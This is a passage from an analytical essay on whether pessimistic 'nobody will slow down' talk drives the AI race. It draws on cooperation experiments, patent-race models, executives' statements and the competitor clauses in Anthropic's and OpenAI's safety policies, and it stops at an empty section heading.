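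For AI companies, this means that fatalism does the most damage when all the leading companies would hold back if the others did. If one would race regardless and the rest insist on matching it, optimistic talk won't keep them holding back for long. However, AI companies could in principle write a contract, exclude a free rider or ask a government to fine it, which players in these games can't do. The companies would then need less trust.

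### Cooperating with a computer

Some apparent conditional cooperation may come from misunderstanding the rules. For *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022), researchers at the University of Lausanne had 845 participants fill in the contribution table twice, once for a group of people and once for a group of three computer players that contributed at random. Computers have no use for money, so a participant who understood the payoffs had no reason to give them anything.

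Yet 69 percent of participants cooperated conditionally with the computers, compared with 76 percent with people, and they gave the computers 89 percent as much as they gave people. Only 7 percent fit the usual interpretation by cooperating conditionally with people and giving the computers nothing.

The researchers suggest that many participants mistake the game for something like a stag hunt, and so respond to what they expect of others only because they have misread the payoffs. A company with billions at stake has much more reason to check the payoffs than a student playing for a few francs. Contributions in repeated games also fall as players learn what pays. If confusion explains most conditional cooperation, a well-advised company in a true prisoner's dilemma would show little of it.

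Some evidence also suggests that people understand the game. Other experimenters changed it so that matching the others' contributions benefited the group at some levels and not at others. Most of the people who had matched strongly in the standard game now did so only where it helped the group, which would be unlikely if they were confused. The Lausanne results also matter much less for a company that really is in an assurance game, because responding to expectations is not a mistake there.

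### The AI race experiment

Public-goods games leave out speed, prizes and the fear of losing. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han added all three in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, an online study in which pairs of strangers played rival technology companies. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved their company forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. Each then saw the other's choice. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

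Unsafe development also earned more in every round. If both players chose Safe, they got 1 point each, and if both chose Unsafe, they got 2 each. If only one chose Unsafe, that player got 2.4 and the other got 0.6. But each Unsafe move added to the risk of a setback that would wipe out everything the player had earned. For a player who always chose Unsafe, this risk reached its maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game. The risk applied only to players who won or tied.

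The table shows the average number of points a player would earn if both players had to pick one action and keep to it for the whole race. It also shows the threshold belief these payoffs imply. The last column shows how often people played Unsafe after the first round.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Both Unsafe | Safe against an Unsafe rival | Threshold belief | Actual Unsafe play |
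|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 | none | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 | 68% | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 | 3% | 56% |

When the maximum risk is 10 percent, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does. The 60 and 90 percent versions are assurance games, in which Safe is better only if the rival is likely enough to play Safe too. The likelihood required is much lower at 90 percent, where even a slight chance is enough. If people had chosen by comparing these payoffs, they should almost never have played Unsafe at 90 percent, but they played it just as often as at 60 percent.

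One reason may be that players could mix the two actions. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move is enough to win by half a step and adds little risk. Fernández Domingos and Han compared four simple strategies and found that always playing Safe was never stable, even at 90 percent. At that level, the stable strategy was to start Safe and then copy the rival's previous move.

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would play Unsafe less often at 90 percent than at 60 percent. They also expected people who took more risks in a separate gambling task to behave differently in the race. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers then added the 10 percent version, in which people did play Unsafe somewhat more often, and searched for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Their other findings all come from this search, so they are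 weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

The clearest pattern was that people responded to their rival's last move. Among players who had just played Safe, the odds of playing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if their rival had played Unsafe (a coefficient of about 0.61), which is equivalent to a 65 percent chance rather than a 50 percent chance. A simpler model that doesn't separate players by their own last move gives an odds ratio of 2.3. But the type of model the researchers had planned in advance, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout, gives only 1.3 and narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.057). Part of the apparent response may therefore only reflect that some pairs are reckless in most rounds.

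The finding in the paper's title is more fragile. In the most detailed model, each additional step behind raised the odds of Unsafe play by about a third when both players had just played Safe (p = 0.048). The effect is not significant if the model leaves out the players' first-round choices. For players who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimate points slightly the other way, with those further ahead more likely to play Unsafe again.

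Players in this experiment couldn't send messages, so they could react only to what a rival had done and how far it had got. After the race, the researchers asked participants whether they had expected their competitor to play Safe or Unsafe more often, but they collected the answers as free text and didn't report them. A player who answered an Unsafe move with another may have concluded that the rival would keep racing, or may have wanted to get even. An announcement could have the same effect as the move in the first case, but probably not in the second.

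The setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, so a rival's recklessness was purely a competitive threat. If an AI company caused a catastrophe, its rivals would suffer too. That might make them more willing to hold back together, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Correcting pessimism about other people

The best evidence that mistaken pessimism holds people back comes from research on climate change. Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2024), in *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change*, surveyed 8,000 American adults in 2021. In the first wave of 2,000, 62 percent said they try to fight global warming, but the average guess was that 51 percent do. The gap was wider on whether Americans should try to fight it. While 79 percent believed they should, the average guess was 61 percent.

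People may exaggerate their own good behavior in surveys, which would make others' guesses about them look too pessimistic. The researchers therefore asked each participant to divide $450 between themselves and a climate charity, and carried out the decisions of 25 people chosen at random. Participants in the first wave gave $225 on average. A separate group, later asked to guess this figure, answered $128 on average, so people underestimated each other's generosity even when real money was involved.

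In the second wave, the researchers told some of the 6,000 participants the true figures before those participants divided the money. Learning that 62 percent of Americans try to fight global warming raised donations by $12, or 4.7 percent, and learning that 79 percent think people should do so raised them by $16, or 6.3 percent. Both messages also increased support for climate policies such as a carbon tax. Most of the increase in donations came from people who had guessed too low, as one would expect if correcting their guesses caused it.

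The message about what other people do raised donations by $39 among people who didn't believe that humans cause climate change, but had no clear effect on those who did. This is somewhat encouraging for anyone who wants reluctant AI companies to join an agreement, because it suggests that news about what others are doing can influence people whom warnings about the danger haven't persuaded.

The same team then worked on a much larger survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. 69 percent said they would give 1 percent of their household income every month to fight global warming, but on average people thought only 43 percent of others in their country would. The average guess was too low in every country. For each percentage point higher that people guessed, they were 0.46 percentage points more likely to be willing themselves. If that relationship were entirely causal, closing the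 26-point gap would raise the share of people willing to contribute by about 12 percentage points. But the survey didn't change anyone's beliefs, and some people probably assume that others resemble them, so the true effect is likely to be smaller.

Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, in which most people privately favor something but wrongly believe that most others don't. It can sustain itself because people who expect little of others do little themselves, which confirms the others' low expectations. Coxon describes AI executives who sound calm in the press but express fear in private. This would fit the pattern if the executives don't know how frightened the others are.

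Researchers could look for the same gap in AI by asking employees at each leading company whether they would support a joint slowdown and how many people at rival companies they think would. They could ask American and Chinese experts the same pair of questions about each other. The July statement shows that its signatories wanted tools for pacing, but not what they had previously thought of one another. We also can't assume that insiders are too pessimistic. The Americans in the climate survey were roughly right about how many others were politically active on the issue, and they overestimated how many used green electricity.

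Even if the gap were large, we wouldn't know how much correcting it would help. The increases in donations were real but small, and each participant could give slightly more by moving a slider. A company deciding whether to delay its next model faces something closer to a yes-or-no choice, so a small rise in its confidence would matter only if it brought the company to the level at which it would choose to delay.

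### Discouraging messages

Fatalist talk pushes beliefs in the opposite direction from these corrections, and its effects might not mirror theirs. There is a hint of this in the American climate experiment, where the true figures should have disappointed participants who had guessed too high. Andre and colleagues found no sign that these people gave less. Their donations rose slightly, by an amount that could easily have been chance. But the news was only mildly bad. Someone who had guessed 75 percent still learned that a majority of Americans were trying, which is very different from hearing that nobody is.

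The random forecasts in the bank-run experiments are closer to fatalism, because some predicted that many depositors would withdraw. These forecasts caused runs, but only in some versions of the game. People also differ in how easily they can be discouraged. The 30 percent of Zurich students who gave nothing, however much others gave, couldn't have given less after hearing bad news. Good news also affected people differently in a field experiment on charitable giving, where telling people that many others had given raised contributions on average, but not among those who had never given.

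In a study published in 2024, Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and a large group of colleagues tested eleven short climate interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A gloomy account of the consequences of climate change did more than any other intervention to make people share information about it. But none of the eleven persuaded people to do more of a tedious task that paid for planting trees, and several led them to do less. This suggests that alarm can spread widely without producing much effort. It is weak evidence about race fatalism, because a person can believe that the climate is in terrible danger and also that everyone else is about to act.

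These results suggest that fatalist talk could plausibly reduce cooperation, but only among people who would have cooperated if they had expected others to. The evidence that good news increases effort is considerably stronger than the evidence that bad news reduces it.

### Playing at being OpenAI or China

Role-playing games come closer than any of these experiments to the choices that AI companies and governments face. In Intelligence Rising, players represent the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to develop radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what three senior facilitators learned from 43 games held between 2020 and 2024.

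The companies in these games usually ended up racing, and they stressed safety to governments while often neglecting it internally. Cooperation was difficult and generally happened only when a government stepped in. Even after players agreed to slow down, they had trouble trusting each other, and deception was common. But good outcomes almost always required rivals to coordinate.

Benton or Gao might recognize this picture, but the games can't show that expecting a race caused one. The designers built the game around a race, partly to make players aware of catastrophic risks. Players presumably also arrived knowing that AI companies are said to be racing, and no comparison group played without that premise. The findings come from facilitators' recollections and judgment.

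The games are better for finding moves that simple models leave out. Players very often stole each other's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) or algorithmic secrets, and several teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time. If this happened in reality, racing alone would be worth less than companies imagine. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum proposed this as one of their changes to the payoffs.

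With one small change, facilitators could also use Intelligence Rising to test the effects of fatalism. They could tell half of the groups that insiders at every company say nobody will slow down, and tell the other half that those insiders would slow down if others did. They could then count how many agreements the players in each half reach and keep.

### From individuals to companies

Nearly all of this evidence comes from individuals who played for small sums and answered to no one. An AI company's chief executive who wanted to match a rival's restraint would have to persuade the board, investors and lawyers. They may well ask what the company gains by it, and fairness to a competitor is a weak reason. This suggests that companies will show less conditional cooperation than students do, unless restraint is also in their interest.

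Groups also seem to be more suspicious than individuals. In prisoner's dilemma experiments from the late 1980s onward, Chester Insko, John Schopler and other psychologists repeatedly found that groups playing against groups competed more than individuals did, partly because members expected the other group to compete. If companies behave like these groups, their distrust may be stronger than an individual's and harder to correct. But it may already be so strong that another interview with a fatalistic insider makes no difference.

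Other differences favor cooperation among AI companies. The students in Zurich were anonymous and played once, while the leading AI companies know each other, hire each other's staff and will go on competing for years. A company can also publish a policy on what it will do if its rivals hold back, which is rather like a student's contribution table. But unlike the students, the company can change its policy after seeing what the others have done.

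The experiments apply most directly to individuals inside the companies. An engineer deciding whether to object to a rushed release, sign an open letter or resign will wonder who else will do the same. If a respected colleague says that nobody will stop, that claim covers the engineer's coworkers as well as rival companies.

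## From expectations to spending and safety commitments

Companies leave better evidence of their reasons than individual engineers, who rarely record why they kept quiet about a rushed release. Executives explain their budgets to shareholders, lawsuits have made some of their private emails public, and several companies have published rules for what they will do if a rival neglects safety. It is fairly easy to find documents that give a belief about rivals as a reason for a decision, but much harder to find a decision that would have gone the other way without that belief.

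### When a rival's spending discourages one's own

Race fatalists assume that a company will spend more if it expects its rivals to spend more. Economists have studied this in patent races, in which several firms pursue the same invention and the first to succeed takes most of the reward. They found that a firm that expects its rivals to spend more may spend either more or less itself.

Suppose two AI companies compete for a prize worth $100 billion, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. If a company spends x billion dollars and expects its rival to spend y billion, its expected profit in billions is 100x/(x + y) − x. This profit is highest when x = 10√y − y.

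| Expected rival spending | Company's best response |
|---|---|
| $4 billion | $16 billion |
| $25 billion | $25 billion |
| $64 billion | $16 billion |
| $81 billion | $9 billion |
| $100 billion | nothing |

A company that expects its rival to spend $4 billion spends $16 billion itself. If it learns that the rival will actually spend $25 billion, it raises its own spending to $25 billion. But if it then learns that the rival will spend $64 billion, it cuts its spending back to $16 billion because each extra dollar now does little for its chances, and it gives up if the rival will spend $100 billion.

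Both companies can correctly predict each other's spending only if each spends $25 billion, so an exaggerated belief about a rival's spending doesn't make itself true in this race. A company that wrongly expects its rival to spend $64 billion spends $16 billion itself, a rival that sees this spends $24 billion, and after another round or two both are back at about $25 billion. Beliefs about the prize have a more lasting effect. Each company ends up spending a quarter of what the two think the prize is worth, so if both come to value it at $200 billion, each spends $50 billion. Insiders often say both that AI is the most valuable technology in history and that nobody will stop, but the first claim may raise spending more.

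Glenn Loury found a similar discouraging effect in a 1979 model in which every firm pays for its research at the start. The more firms enter, the less each one spends, although the invention tends to arrive sooner. A year later, Tom Lee and Louis Wilde changed one assumption so that firms pay as they go and stop when one of them wins. In their model, each firm spends faster when it has more rivals, because a high rate of spending costs less in total if the race will probably end soon.

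AI companies commit money to data centers long before they know who will win, as in Loury's model, but they pay salaries and rent computing time as they go, which is closer to Lee and Wilde's. News of a determined rival might therefore make a company rush its current AI model but hesitate to commit to its next data center.

A company's position in the race also affects how hard it competes. Drew Fudenberg, Jean Tirole and two colleagues showed in 1983 that a firm only slightly behind may drop out if it can see no way to overtake, after which the leader can slow down. If the follower might leap ahead, or if neither firm can see where the other stands, both keep racing hard. AI companies that keep their best models internal are closer to this second case. In Ulrich Doraszelski's 2003 model, where firms build up knowledge as they go, the firm behind also works harder to catch up under some conditions.

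In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, applied this research to safety. When one company moves money from safety to speed, its rivals' chances of winning fall, which gives them a reason to do the same. They can respond to what they expect it to spend without seeing its accounts. In the worst case, the companies cut safety until winning is barely worth the risk of releasing the product.

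Drug companies also gain from being first, but they don't usually neglect safety to get there. Askell and colleagues think this is because regulation, liability and customers make safety failures expensive for the company responsible. A drug company that expects a rival to skip clinical trials still has little reason to skip its own, because it would not get approval. Strong outside checks like these make pessimism about rivals less likely to lead a company to cut its own safety work.

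They also concede that being first may not be worth much in AI, since latecomers in other industries have often done better by learning from the leader's mistakes. If so, companies are racing partly because they overestimate the benefit of being first. They warn that treating companies as if they cared only about profit "can be self-fulfilling", but they offer no evidence that this has happened.

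### "Someone other than Google"

On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman, then president of the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first", and he proposed a Manhattan Project for AI. They announced OpenAI that December. The email became public in 2024 through Musk's lawsuit against the company.

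Altman expressed this fatalism about the race in private, with no investors or legislators to impress, so it is better evidence of what he believed than anything he has said in public. The belief that nobody could stop AI was also a reason for founding OpenAI, which then made AI harder to stop. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google's managers reportedly declared a "code red" within weeks.

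However, Altman probably didn't change Musk's mind. Musk had been warning about Google's AI work for some time, so the two were acting on a belief they already shared. They also had other reasons, including ambition and the chance to recruit some of the best researchers in the field. Google, which had bought DeepMind in 2014, would have continued without them, though perhaps with less hurry to release a chatbot. Altman was fatalistic about stopping AI, but at least in that email, he wasn't fatalistic about overseeing it. He wrote that the new organization would comply with all regulation and aggressively support it.

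The same reasoning soon produced another competitor at the frontier. Dario Amodei and his cofounders left OpenAI because they thought it took safety too lightly. They started Anthropic, as Google's critics had started OpenAI, to reduce the danger of leaving the technology to somebody else.

### An essay with a fund attached

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of the OpenAI team that worked on controlling superintelligent AI, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He thought AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, expected companies to build trillion-dollar computing clusters by the end of the decade, and argued that the United States had to stay ahead of China. He then started an investment fund with the same name. By August 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, and had gained 47 percent in the first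 half of that year.

The forecast of a race thus attracted investment, but little of the money reached the companies in the race. The fund invests largely in listed companies, and somebody who buys a listed share usually pays its previous owner, not the company. Even if all $1.5 billion had gone into data centers, it would have been small compared with the well over $300 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent on buildings and equipment in 2025. The fund's returns also don't show that the essays caused the boom, because an investor who correctly predicts that companies will buy more chips makes money whether or not anyone reads the prediction.

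Any larger influence Aschenbrenner had would have been on readers who already controlled large budgets. His essays reached people in government and the industry, but by the time they appeared, the big technology companies had been increasing their AI spending for more than a year. He also gained financially from other people believing his forecast, so readers have the same reason to discount it as they have to discount an executive's remarks before a funding round.

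### The risk of spending too little

Executives have been open about why they spend so much. On an earnings call in July 2024, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that the greater risk was being too slow.

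This argument works like a threshold belief. Suppose that building too little costs a company ten times as much as building too much, and let p be the probability that it will need the extra capacity. Building is the better bet if 10p > 1 − p, or when p is above 1/11 (about 9 percent). If the company needs the capacity only because its rivals are racing, it would have to be about 91 percent confident that they would all hold back before canceling an order.

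An executive who sees the costs this way will hardly react to fatalist talk, because their confidence in rivals is probably already far below 91 percent. Encouraging news would also have little effect unless there was a great deal of it. These statements are therefore good evidence that fear of falling behind supports the spending, but weak evidence that another fatalist interview would increase it.

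Pichai's remark may not have been mainly about rivals, either. He added that Alphabet could use the infrastructure for other things if it built too much. Companies also need capacity to meet customer demand, and Microsoft repeatedly told investors in 2024 and 2025 that demand exceeded what it could supply.

### Zarkesh's account of Anthropic

Shaya Zarkesh's letter to his former colleagues, dated November 26, 2026 and updated on December 1, describes how a belief about rivals can change a company's strategy. According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to research capabilities at all, then decided to stay near the frontier without accelerating it. Later it came to see progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, as desirable. At every stage, people who thought Anthropic more likely than its competitors to do good had an altruistic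 reason to keep it ahead. Zarkesh was disturbed by how hard it seemed to be to get approval for anything that might make the company fall behind.

Other critics tell a similar story. *What could be more topical on the EAF* summarizes one critic's claim that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models, and then released some that Anthropic itself described as frontier models. But we can't tell from a change of strategy what caused it. A company that at first doubted whether to build powerful models, and then acquired customers and billions of dollars from investors, might have made the same change even if it thought well of OpenAI.

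One of Zarkesh's own examples fits this simpler explanation. Anthropic had decided to stop offering zero data retention, which means not storing what business customers send to its models, and then reversed the decision. Zarkesh cites this as a safety policy dropped because of competition. Presumably Anthropic was worried about losing customers to companies that still offered zero data retention. It needed to know only what its rivals were selling to have that worry, not what they intended.

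His letter also gives some evidence on whether Anthropic's distrust of its competitors was a reason for pushing the frontier or an excuse. Zarkesh says he saw those competitors come to share many of Anthropic's concerns about AI. If distrust was the reason, this should have made Anthropic less eager to push, but by his account it became more eager. Either its leaders didn't revise their view of their rivals, as he suspects, or something else was driving the company. In either case, anything a rival might say would have less influence on Anthropic.

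Amodei has defended Anthropic's position as a "race to the top", in which safety practices spread from the leading developer to the others. According to IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), a Chinese report on Business Insider's coverage, Zarkesh thinks this has failed because Anthropic alienated the people it hoped to influence. He complained that Amodei gave only one sentence to an important safety disclosure by OpenAI. He wants Amodei and Altman to spend more time talking to each other.

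The evidence on this point is partly against him. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organization GovAI, counts 11 other companies, including OpenAI, that adopted safety frameworks similar to Anthropic's after it published the first one in 2023. Rivals evidently can copy a company they don't get along with, at least when copying requires little sacrifice. Nobody knows yet whether they would follow it in something that demands much more, such as a long delay.

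Anthropic declined to comment on the letter, according to Business Insider, as cited in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (Faisal, 2026). Its side of the argument therefore has to come from its published policy, which addresses the same question in detail.

### Writing an expectation into a rule

In 2025, Anthropic still described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The February 2026 rewrite removed the promise to pause regardless of what other developers did. In the introduction to the lightly revised April version, Anthropic attributed the change to a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, it argued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one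 would lose its ability to do safety research.

In the next sentence of the introduction, Anthropic writes that "[a]lthough this situation has not yet arisen, it looks likely enough" to prepare for. Anthropic changed the rule because it expected a rival to take advantage of its restraint, and it did not claim that any had done so. No other document described here connects a forecast about competitors so directly with the loss of a safety commitment.

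Competition was only one of the reasons for the rewrite. In the longer version of Jared Kaplan's remark quoted by PC Gamer, he cited "the rapid advance of AI" before he mentioned competitors "blazing ahead". Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had written that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed one of the thresholds at which the old policy called for stronger safeguards. A company in that position has a motive to loosen the policy even if it has no rivals. According to Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the changes at Anthropic, maintains that making such specific commitments was a mistake from the start.

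A set of conditions replaced the promise. The version of July 8, 2026 has an appendix that covers three scenarios involving competitors. OpenAI had already published its own condition in April 2025, in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out the safeguards its models need. OpenAI wrote that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements".

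| Clause | What has to be true of rivals | What the company then does |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | One has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May relax its own requirements |
| Anthropic, "in the lead" | None will soon develop a highly capable model | Delays as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained |
| Anthropic, "strong safety measures" | All who have or will soon have such a model can make that argument | Delays as needed until it matches or exceeds their overall risk reduction |
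| Anthropic, "general upleveling" | One has a clearly better safeguard that costs no more to adopt | Makes a significant effort to match it, but doesn't necessarily delay |

OpenAI attached several limits to its clause. Before making an adjustment, it would have to confirm rigorously that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Talk alone can't meet the first condition, so a rival executive's claim that nobody will slow down gives OpenAI no right to relax anything.

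Both conditions that could oblige Anthropic to delay depend on expectations. Anthropic counts as being in the lead only if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon catch up, and its duty to delay lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The other condition requires "strong evidence that all competitors who have developed, or will soon develop" such a model can show that it is safe. The policy gives no number for strong evidence. If strong evidence means 90 percent confidence, and there are four such competitors who decide independently, Anthropic would have to be about 97 percent confident in each.

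Anthropic is most likely to be in a situation between these two cases, where a few rivals are close behind and at least one has weak safeguards or keeps them secret. The appendix doesn't oblige it to delay in that situation. Anthropic admits that it will often know too little about its rivals to tell whether one of the scenarios applies. It would then use its best judgment, and would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases the appendix doesn't cover. That leaves the decision to the people Zarkesh considers too pessimistic about competitors.

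The two companies' clauses therefore have opposite defaults. OpenAI keeps its safeguards unless it can confirm that a rival has been careless, while Anthropic has to delay only if it has evidence that the others are careful or far behind. When two companies would each hold back if the other did, the default can determine whether they do. If both follow a rule like OpenAI's, they start out restrained and stay that way until one is caught cheating. If both follow a rule like Anthropic's and neither is clearly ahead, each waits for evidence of the other's restraint before holding back, so neither ever does.

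The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because OpenAI's clause concerns the safeguards on a particular kind of model, while Anthropic's concerns holding back development altogether, which is a much greater sacrifice. Anthropic also lists protections that it plans to maintain whatever others do. Its conduct has been less fatalistic than its appendix, too. In November it delayed training its next major model, even though it had not first shown that its rivals were safe.

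Clauses like these can also help companies coordinate. A published condition shows rivals part of how a company will respond to them, so they no longer have to guess at it from interviews. Anthropic's appendix, for example, commits it to matching its competitors if they can all show that their models are safe. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* said more loosely in 2025 that the company's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. If every company is waiting for the others, an outside party could start the process by checking all of them at once. Anthropic comes close to saying this when it writes that third parties should ideally decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems, and which arguments are good enough.

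### Who checks the belief

The rule depends on what Anthropic thinks of its rivals, so it matters who can question that opinion. Under the April version of the policy, if a company report justifies going ahead partly by citing risks from other developers, it must compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with theirs and explain how the comparison affected the decision. If the comparison plays a major role, the chief executive cannot approve the report without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors.

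Anthropic must also describe in such a report what it did to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. This is a modest version of a demand made by Nate Soares, who argues that a company that sets out to build superintelligence because others would do it worse has an even greater responsibility to change the circumstances that force the choice. The demand is a fair test of sincerity. A company that races only because its rivals do should be willing to give up a good deal for an arrangement that stops all of them, whereas one that wants to win will find fault with every arrangement proposed.

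These rules may soon matter in practice. The first two scenarios in the appendix concern "highly capable" models, which are those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, for example by doubling the pace at which capabilities improve. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on November 10, 2026 Anthropic told prospective shareholders it had met this threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had written, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The lead scenario applies to a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so the company may already have to decide whether its competitors are close behind. If they are not, it must delay until it has a strong safety argument, and if they are, it must look into how safe those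 competitors are.

### Demand, profits and technical progress

Spending is harder to trace to a belief than policy is, because budgets don't come with a written explanation. Samuel Marks of Anthropic named both commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and either would lead to much the same spending. Companies would build data centers if customers were waiting for computing power, if they had large profits to invest, or if larger models kept proving more useful. All three were true in the years when insiders talked most about a race.

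Technical progress is the most troublesome of these explanations because it can cause both the talk and the outcome, as the fall in farm prices could in the bank example. An impressive new model can alarm insiders and bring in orders and investment in the same month.

There is some direct evidence about timing, as opposed to total spending. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones and seemed to have cost much less to build. Within days Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "invigorating to have a new competitor" and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases" in response. But he was reacting to a working product. To show that talk has the same effect, we would need a similar remark about a rival's interview or essay.

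### What an event study would need

Financial economists often measure the effect of news with an event study. They estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market, then calculate how far they departed from that pattern when the news came out. If a chipmaker's shares usually rise 1.5 percent when the market rises 1 percent, but rise 4 percent on the day of the news after the same market rise, the abnormal return is 2.5 percent.

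To apply this to race fatalism, a researcher would need precisely dated statements that surprised investors and changed their beliefs about rivals' willingness to hold back, but not about the technology, its customers or the law. Few insider statements qualify. Coxon's resignation, for example, was also news about danger, morale at Anthropic and perhaps coming regulation.

The researcher would also need many such statements. Suppose fatalist news moves a chipmaker's shares by 1 percent, and their abnormal return on an ordinary day has a standard deviation of 2.5 percent. The researcher couldn't distinguish the effect from noise using one event. Averaging over 25 independent events would reduce the standard error to 0.5 percent, just enough to detect the effect.

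The direction of the movements could help distinguish a race from ordinary demand. If customers want more AI, both chipmakers and AI companies should gain. If investors merely learn that no company will hold back, chipmakers should still gain from higher sales, but AI companies could lose because each has to spend more to keep its position. Even a clear result would be evidence only about investors' expectations, so the researcher would still have to check whether the companies' budgets changed.

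No published event study seems to isolate the effect of statements about rivals' resolve. DeepSeek's release is probably the nearest thing to a natural experiment on beliefs about rivals. On January 27, 2025, as investors reacted to the release, Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent, wiping out nearly $600 billion of market value. Investors seem to have concluded that good models need fewer chips, not that a closer Chinese rival would make American companies buy more. Eight days later, Alphabet announced that it would spend about $75 billion on buildings and equipment that year, up from about $53 billion the year before. It had probably planned most of this spending before DeepSeek drew wide attention, so neither the fall in Nvidia's shares nor the announcement shows how Alphabet reacted to the competition.

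The fall in AI shares in the autumn of 2026 is even less suitable. On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5 percent, and Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data center construction. None of these worries is about whether rivals will hold back, and the last concerns regulation, which fatalist talk is supposed to influence. The best-known warnings had come out weeks or months earlier. Anthropic had no listed shares that could have reacted, since it was still amending the prospectus for its stock market listing five days after the drop. Causation could also run the other way, since companies that find it harder to raise money may start to speak more warmly of slowing down.

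An experiment would avoid these problems, and economists have shown that one can work with real firms. In a 2020 paper, Olivier Coibion, Yuriy Gorodnichenko and Tiziano Ropele studied an Italian business survey in which a random group of firms regularly received the latest inflation figure before answering. They found that firms led to expect higher inflation raised their prices, borrowed more, and cut employment and investment. A researcher could tell a random half of AI executives how many people at rival companies would support a joint slowdown, and later compare the two groups' company spending. There are too few frontier companies for this comparison to be very informative on its own, but the survey could also include the hundreds of smaller developers, chip suppliers and data center builders whose plans depend on whether the race continues.

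## How race claims reach lawmakers

An AI company can hold back only its own models, but Congress could bind every American company at once. An executive who says "we would slow down, but our competitors won't" is therefore giving lawmakers a good reason to regulate. People in Washington have more often used this complaint as a reason not to, partly because the competitor discussed in congressional hearings is usually China, which Congress can't regulate. Inside the companies, it is usually another American company.

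### Talking about a race and running one

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguishes the dangers of an actual AI race, of describing AI development as a race, and of someone winning. In a real race, developers gain by neglecting safety and governance, and conflict between countries becomes more likely. Talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing yet, because governing a powerful new technology takes slow discussion among people with different interests, and those who think they are in a race have little patience for it. The talk may also persuade some of them to start racing. The remaining dangers arise only if someone wins, since the winner might gain enormous power over everybody else.

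Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the race was at least partly real. Companies were already competing for a small pool of researchers, and China had announced in 2017 that it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030. Rules that apply to every developer would help with the dangers of an actual race, but addressing the harm done by race talk requires people to describe AI differently, which is what the two wanted researchers to do.

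By 2025 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had become much more skeptical that the United States and China were racing at all. In "The Most Dangerous Fiction", which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length, he wrote that the story of a US–China race for global dominance began as a fiction and in significant respects remained one. "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win," he wrote, and he thought people in China did not generally think about AI that way. He saw the real race to AGI as mostly between American companies. If he is right, Congress could slow most of that race without China's cooperation.

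He also warned that the fiction could make itself true. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a Cambridge essay collection, gives the same warning. In it, the war historian Lawrence Freedman describes how domestic pressures can lock countries into such races as much as real geopolitical need does. In the United States, much of that pressure has come from technology companies.

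### Eight years of warnings about China

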